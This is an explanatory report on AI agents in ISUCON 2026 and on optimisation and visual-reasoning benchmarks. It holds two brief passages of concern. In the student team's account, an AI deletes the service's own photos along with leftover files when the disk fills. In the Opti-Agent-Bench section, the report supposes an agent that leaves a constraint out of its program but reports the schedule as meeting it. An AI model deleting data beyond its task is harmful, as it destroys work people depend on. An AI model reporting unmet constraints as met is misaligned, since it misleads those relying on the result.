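The models also did badly at learning prices by trial and error. A script that could read the sellers' hidden minimum prices needed one offer for each player it signed, whereas the typical model needed 30. After hundreds of rejections, the models still had not learned what the limit was. In this game, each rejected offer raises the price the seller will accept, whereas in an AHC an agent can test a thousand programs on the same inputs without changing the problem.

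## Less tightly specified work: ISUCON 2026 and business optimisation

Much engineering work, unlike an AHC problem, has no fully stated goal. ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to speed up a web service, is closer to ordinary engineering in this respect. An AI agent still won it in 2026, running all day without help, after a person had spent more than three months preparing its harness. In business optimisation, someone must also turn a client's wishes into a formula before searching for a good answer.

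### A photo service on three continents

ISUCON is short for a Japanese phrase meaning roughly "nice speed-up contest". It began in 2011, and teams have one to three members, according to ISUCON's sponsor brochure (2026). Every team receives the same slow web service and may rewrite it as long as it still behaves correctly. A benchmark program simulates the service's users for a minute and awards points for successful actions.

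The service on 31 October 2026 was ISUReal, an invented social network for sharing photos. whywaita (2026), one of the problem's writers, describes it in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*. Users live in Asia, Europe or America. Each region has set times for posting, and users must post a photo before they can see their friends' photos. Each team had two servers in Asia, one in Europe and one in America, and the organisers' router added 100 milliseconds to communication between regions. At the start, one database in Asia served everyone, so a page in Europe that made three database queries in a row spent 0.3 seconds waiting on the network.

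Waiting also reduced the number of users. Someone who finished the posting step within 0.25 seconds invited two friends for the next day. The figure fell to 1.5 at one second and to zero at two seconds or more. If 100 people all posted within 0.25 seconds, there would be 300 users the next day, compared with 250 if they took one second. A team that worked out this rule would know that going below 0.25 seconds brought no further growth.

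The scoring formula only added up successful actions, with those in Europe and America worth 1.5 times the points. Teams had to infer from the benchmark's behaviour which actions the simulated users would perform most often and what made the number of users grow.

The parts of the service also interacted. Copying the data to every region avoided the 100-millisecond delay, but the copies had to match at all times, because the entire run failed if a deleted photo still appeared in someone's feed. Sending large photos between regions could saturate the connection and delay the copying. Each image address also needed a signature, which took 1,000 repetitions of a calculation, and the servers had to reject damaged photos and block abusive users.

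### Designing a problem for teams with agents

The previous ISUCON took place in December 2024, before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code. By 2026, many people who practised on old ISUCON problems reported that agents quickly beat the original winning scores. The organisers considered restricting AI but decided to allow everything, partly because they could not enforce a ban and partly because they thought the fastest service should win, however a team had made it.

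The problem-setters worried that spending on agents would decide the contest, so they tried to write a problem in which human direction would help. According to whywaita, they wanted the hard part to be working out how users behaved, since agents already speed up code easily. They also put many clues outside the source code, in logs, server settings and stored data. Because agents can do so much in eight hours, they gave the problem far more elements than in earlier years.

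The organisers left out one traditional element, the "N+1" mistake, in which a program makes one query for a list and then another for each item. Agents fix it very easily. It would also have made the initial service far too slow, since with the delay between regions, a list of 20 items would take 21 queries and more than two seconds of waiting.

Of the 856 registered teams, 662 completed a benchmark run during the contest. These teams made 37,568 runs in total, or about 57 each. On a short AHC problem, ALE-Agent could test around a thousand programs in half the time.

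Some teams apparently let their agents write to the organisers too. whywaita describes questions that quoted the rules, listed the constraints the team would respect and promised to do nothing without permission. One team sent three in about eight minutes. The questions were well organised and easy to answer, but the organisers may need a way to sort such questions in future.

### An unattended agent wins

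The winner was kawasy, a former chief technology officer of the Japanese company Wantedly. In *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, laiso (2026) relays kawasy's account of building a harness around Claude Code and letting it run for the full eight hours without intervention. Before the contest, kawasy tested different sets of tools on old ISUCON problems, wrote new practice problems and designed the loop in which the agent evaluated its work.

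The agent replaced the database with data held in each server's memory. One server put all changes in order, saved them to a file and sent them to the others, which applied them in the same order. Otherwise, a server could handle a deletion before the post it refers to and leave the photo visible. The agent also calculated image signatures in advance.

laiso considers these fairly classic solutions, and whywaita says that the organisers had expected the best design to keep data in memory within each region. The win is therefore weak evidence that the agent had an unusual idea. It is better evidence that an agent can learn enough about several servers and an unfamiliar benchmark to choose among known solutions, which is what the organisers had hoped would need a person.

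### Two hours of improving the wrong thing

The runner-up's post, *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記* (ichyo, 2026), which is tagged as AI-generated, shows how an agent can lose time when it misunderstands where the points come from. One agent wrote a description of what the service had to do. A second agent designed a faster version from that description without seeing the original code, so that the original's deliberately inefficient design would not influence the new one.

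The first run had scored 3,628 points. The rewritten service scored 92,537 at about 12:30 and, after further changes, 285,574 an hour later. ichyo mostly watched, but sometimes asked questions that led to improvements, such as why one of the Asian servers was idle. Using that server and computing signatures faster brought the score above 200,000.

Over the next two hours, the score rose only to 323,454 while the agents reduced processor load and sped up photo handling. One change lowered the score by making the servers read rejected uploads to the end. Much of the incoming traffic was oversized fake profile pictures, so the servers were now receiving gigabytes of useless data.

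Then the team set aside its earlier conclusions and started again from the access logs and performance measurements alone. It also began using OpenAI's Codex, which proposed the changes that worked. Most logins came from simulated users who logged in, looked at old photos, logged out, exported their data and repeated the cycle. The faster they completed it, the more points the team earned. Each run had about 15,000 logins, which took 120 to 170 milliseconds on average, nearly all of it spent waiting for other regions.

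When each region managed its own users' logins, the score rose from 326,810 to 394,038. Changing how the servers saved logins to disk raised it from 412,119 to 466,166. ichyo thought going back to the logs had helped most and wished the team had done it earlier.

These two hours are the contest's best evidence that an incompletely stated goal can hold agents back. The agents had a score after every run and were improving the service, but not in the way that earned the most points. But agents found the better changes once they looked at fresh evidence, so a new start may have helped more than human insight did.

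Scores varied randomly between runs, which made the feedback less useful than one might expect from a one-minute test. Late in the afternoon, the same code could score from 410,000 to 500,000. The team's last six runs averaged about 463,000, with a standard deviation of about 11,000. Even with that smaller spread, confirming a 2 per cent improvement would take about a dozen runs of each version. One change cut data export time from 493 milliseconds to 35, but the team rejected it because the score fell by 6 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance.

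Only the last run counted, so ichyo's team also had to decide when to stop. It kept running the benchmark until a score beat what it could expect from the remaining attempts, and finished with 475,546. The third-placed team had 464,395. If ichyo's team had stopped one run earlier, with 452,697, it would have come fourth.

### The team that left the code to AI

*ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした* (pirosiki, 2026) is a first-hand account of a two-person student team that neither read nor wrote code on the day. They read the manual, studied the simulated users' behaviour, chose the general direction and pushed the AI when it seemed reluctant to attempt something. The team scored 211,213 points, placing 36th overall and second among student teams.

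Several problems came from how parts of the system interacted. Servers in Europe and America kept database connections occupied while waiting for replies from Asia, so requests piled up. The team allowed more connections, which used up the database's memory and made it crash repeatedly. A program that shares connections between requests solved this and raised the score considerably.

The team also moved photos from the database into files but forgot to remove the files left over from earlier runs. When the disk began to fill up, the AI deleted both the leftovers and the photos that came with the service. The team could not run the benchmark properly for about 15 minutes, until it had restored the service's photos.

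The students learned only after the contest that the servers were not identical. Each signature took 0.59 milliseconds on the Asian servers and 0.09 on the others. ichyo had asked whether signing was faster outside Asia, and that question had led to an improvement. The difference was not visible in the source code, but people or agents could have discovered it by checking the machines.

Another team expected its agents to get stuck on small improvements, so its three members each ran agents separately and combined the best changes. ikura-hamu (2026) reports in *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON* that the agents competed for access to the servers and took turns by posting messages in a shared chat. The team finished with about 127,000 points.

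| Entry | Final score | What people did during the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | above 475,546 | left the agent to work alone |
| Runner-up | 475,546 | watched and asked occasional questions |
| Students in 36th place | 211,213 | chose the direction and studied the benchmark |
| Team of three | about 127,000 | ran separate agents and combined their changes |

pirosiki concluded that a team whose members had to give instructions each time was too slow. The table fits that conclusion, but four teams are too few to establish it. The teams that intervened less may simply have had better agents or more experience.

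### What mixed teams can show

ISUCON's ranking cannot show how well people would have done alone, because every team was free to use AI. It also cannot show how much an agent contributed to a mixed team. When two teams using similar models get very different scores, the cause could be their harnesses, instructions or preparation. The runner-up scored more than twice as much as the student team, a difference too large to explain by variation between runs.

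The winning entry does support the narrower conclusion that human direction during the eight hours was not necessary to beat hundreds of teams that could use it. But human expertise still contributed in advance, because kawasy had spent months deciding how the agent should work. An occasional question from an expert might also have improved the winning score.

Separate categories can make the human contribution easier to identify. A 2026 contest in writing code for graphics processors had one category for entries made entirely by agents and another for entries in which people assisted. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report that their team came first in the agent-only category of one track and second in the assisted category, although agents wrote every line in both. These rankings alone don't establish which program was faster.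 The organisers could estimate how much human help added by comparing running times for the same team's entries in both categories.

### From a business request to a formula

ISUCON teams at least had a program that calculated their score. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests an earlier stage of the work, in which an agent must find the optimisation problem in a business request. The benchmark has nine industrial-scale scenarios, written in the language of production managers, logistics planners or financial analysts. The agent must explain the problem, express it mathematically, write and run a program, and report the result.

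Fu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a factory that cuts rolls of packaging film. The factory has three shifts, each of which can process up to 500 metres. Changing to another grade of film takes 45 minutes and wastes about 12 metres. The client wants to fulfil next week's orders with as little waste as possible, then mentions that quality inspectors can handle only 200 metres per shift.

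A standard production model might use the 500-metre limit and plan 1,500 metres a day, but the inspectors could pass only 600, and unfinished work would pile up. The inspection limit also makes production time less valuable. If a shift lasts eight hours, the factory could change grades five times and still process 200 metres of usable film. Avoiding a changeover would save 12 metres of film, but the 45 minutes saved would hardly matter. An agent that overlooks the inspectors could choose the wrong schedule as well as promise too much output.

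The benchmark includes such traps so that copying a familiar model gives a poor or impossible plan. Fu and colleagues score the agent's understanding, mathematical model, program and report separately, and check whether they agree. An agent might correctly write down the inspection limit, leave it out of the program and then report that the schedule meets it. A test that scored only the planned output might even reward this mistake.

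The main failures Fu and colleagues found include omitted constraints, programs that do not match the mathematical model, reports that do not match the program, and methods that stop working on large problems. The first three resemble communication failures between people on an engineering team, though here a single agent does all the work.

These failures suggest that translating a request into a formula is a separate difficulty from optimising the formula. They would show a human advantage only if specialists failed less often on the same requests. The designers also chose scenarios in which familiar models fail, so the results do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary business work.

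The benchmark's scoring also relies on knowing which constraints a correct model should contain, whereas a real client may not have decided on a goal. Opti-Agent-Bench is therefore better evidence about finding requirements in a description than about helping a client choose a goal.

Other results cited by Fu and colleagues have a similar limitation. Fine-tuned models that solved 80 to 95 per cent of problems on simpler benchmarks solved at most 5.5 per cent of a set based on real industrial models. The industrial problems had between 1,000 and a million variables, so the drop could come from their size as well as from the need to infer their structure.

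### Success by kind of research task

Success rates on AI research tasks also vary too much for task length alone to be a convincing explanation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

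METR's fitted curve gives a rough estimate of how much task length would have to differ to explain this gap. If agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks a fifth as long as their 50 per cent horizon, the serving tasks would have to take people about 17 times as long as the monitoring tasks. Tasks that all take two to four hours can differ in length by at most a factor of two. Either the two groups cover a much wider range of lengths, or something else accounts for most of the gap.

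Agents did well at monitoring training runs, even though a run can take days to show whether it has succeeded, so slow feedback does not obviously explain the difference. The agent may only need to notice a failure or an unusual measurement, which it can do before the final model is ready. Code for serving models can often be tested quickly, but it must fit into a large system and remain reliable under heavy use. Unstated requirements and interactions between parts may matter more for this code, as they did in ISUCON.

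The figures are estimates for one company's work, and its researchers chose which tasks to hand over. The figures do not show how often a person would succeed at each kind of task in the same time. They support the claim that the type of task matters as well as its length, but give little reason to single out slow feedback.

### One-minute questions that models miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a very short task can still be hard for a model. One of its 544 questions asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People needed a median of one minute for the picture and spatial questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, in a single turn and without tools.

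Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and 58 per cent of the questions had pictures. If nearly all the perceptual errors involved pictures, questions with pictures were answered wrongly about twice as often as those without.

More reasoning did little to correct these visual errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. A model that has miscounted partly hidden objects may continue reasoning from the wrong number.

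Models showed related weaknesses on two other benchmarks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 61.8 per cent of the counting questions in each of three runs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 per cent of 8,573 failures to visual perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. But both benchmarks consist of visual tasks, so a large share of perceptual errors is weak evidence of how often vision causes failures in other work.

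Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that had already made at least one model fail. Their results therefore show that this weakness exists, but not how common it is. They also do not show that people are more accurate overall. People correctly answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions in the final set, after the selection had removed questions that people often missed. Twelve of the 18 models had a higher average over the whole set, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 97.8 per cent. The human advantage is clearer in the types of questions each group missed. On the larger initial set, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions, while models showed the opposite order.

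The contests in the earlier sections reveal little about this weakness. An AHC agent can view a picture of its solution, but it can usually calculate the score or find a badly placed object from the underlying numbers instead. EdgeBench excluded visual tasks. A person designing a page or checking a machine from a photograph may have no such numbers.

Requiring consistent answers lowered scores further. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer every variant in a set correctly on all four attempts. The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure.

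Some of that fall is expected because all sixteen answers must be right. If a model had a 97.8 per cent chance of success on each answer, independently of the others, it would get all sixteen right only 70 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra managed 92.4 per cent because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Repeated attempts would rarely help on those questions, but the model was more reliable on the rest than its average suggests.

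People would probably lose points under the same requirement. Only 86 of the 136 original questions, or 63 per cent, were solved by all four human participants. This measures agreement between people rather than how consistently one person would answer, and the participants did not attempt the variants. The need for consistency is a good reason not to rely on a model's best attempt in work where every answer counts, but it is not yet evidence of a task property that favours people.
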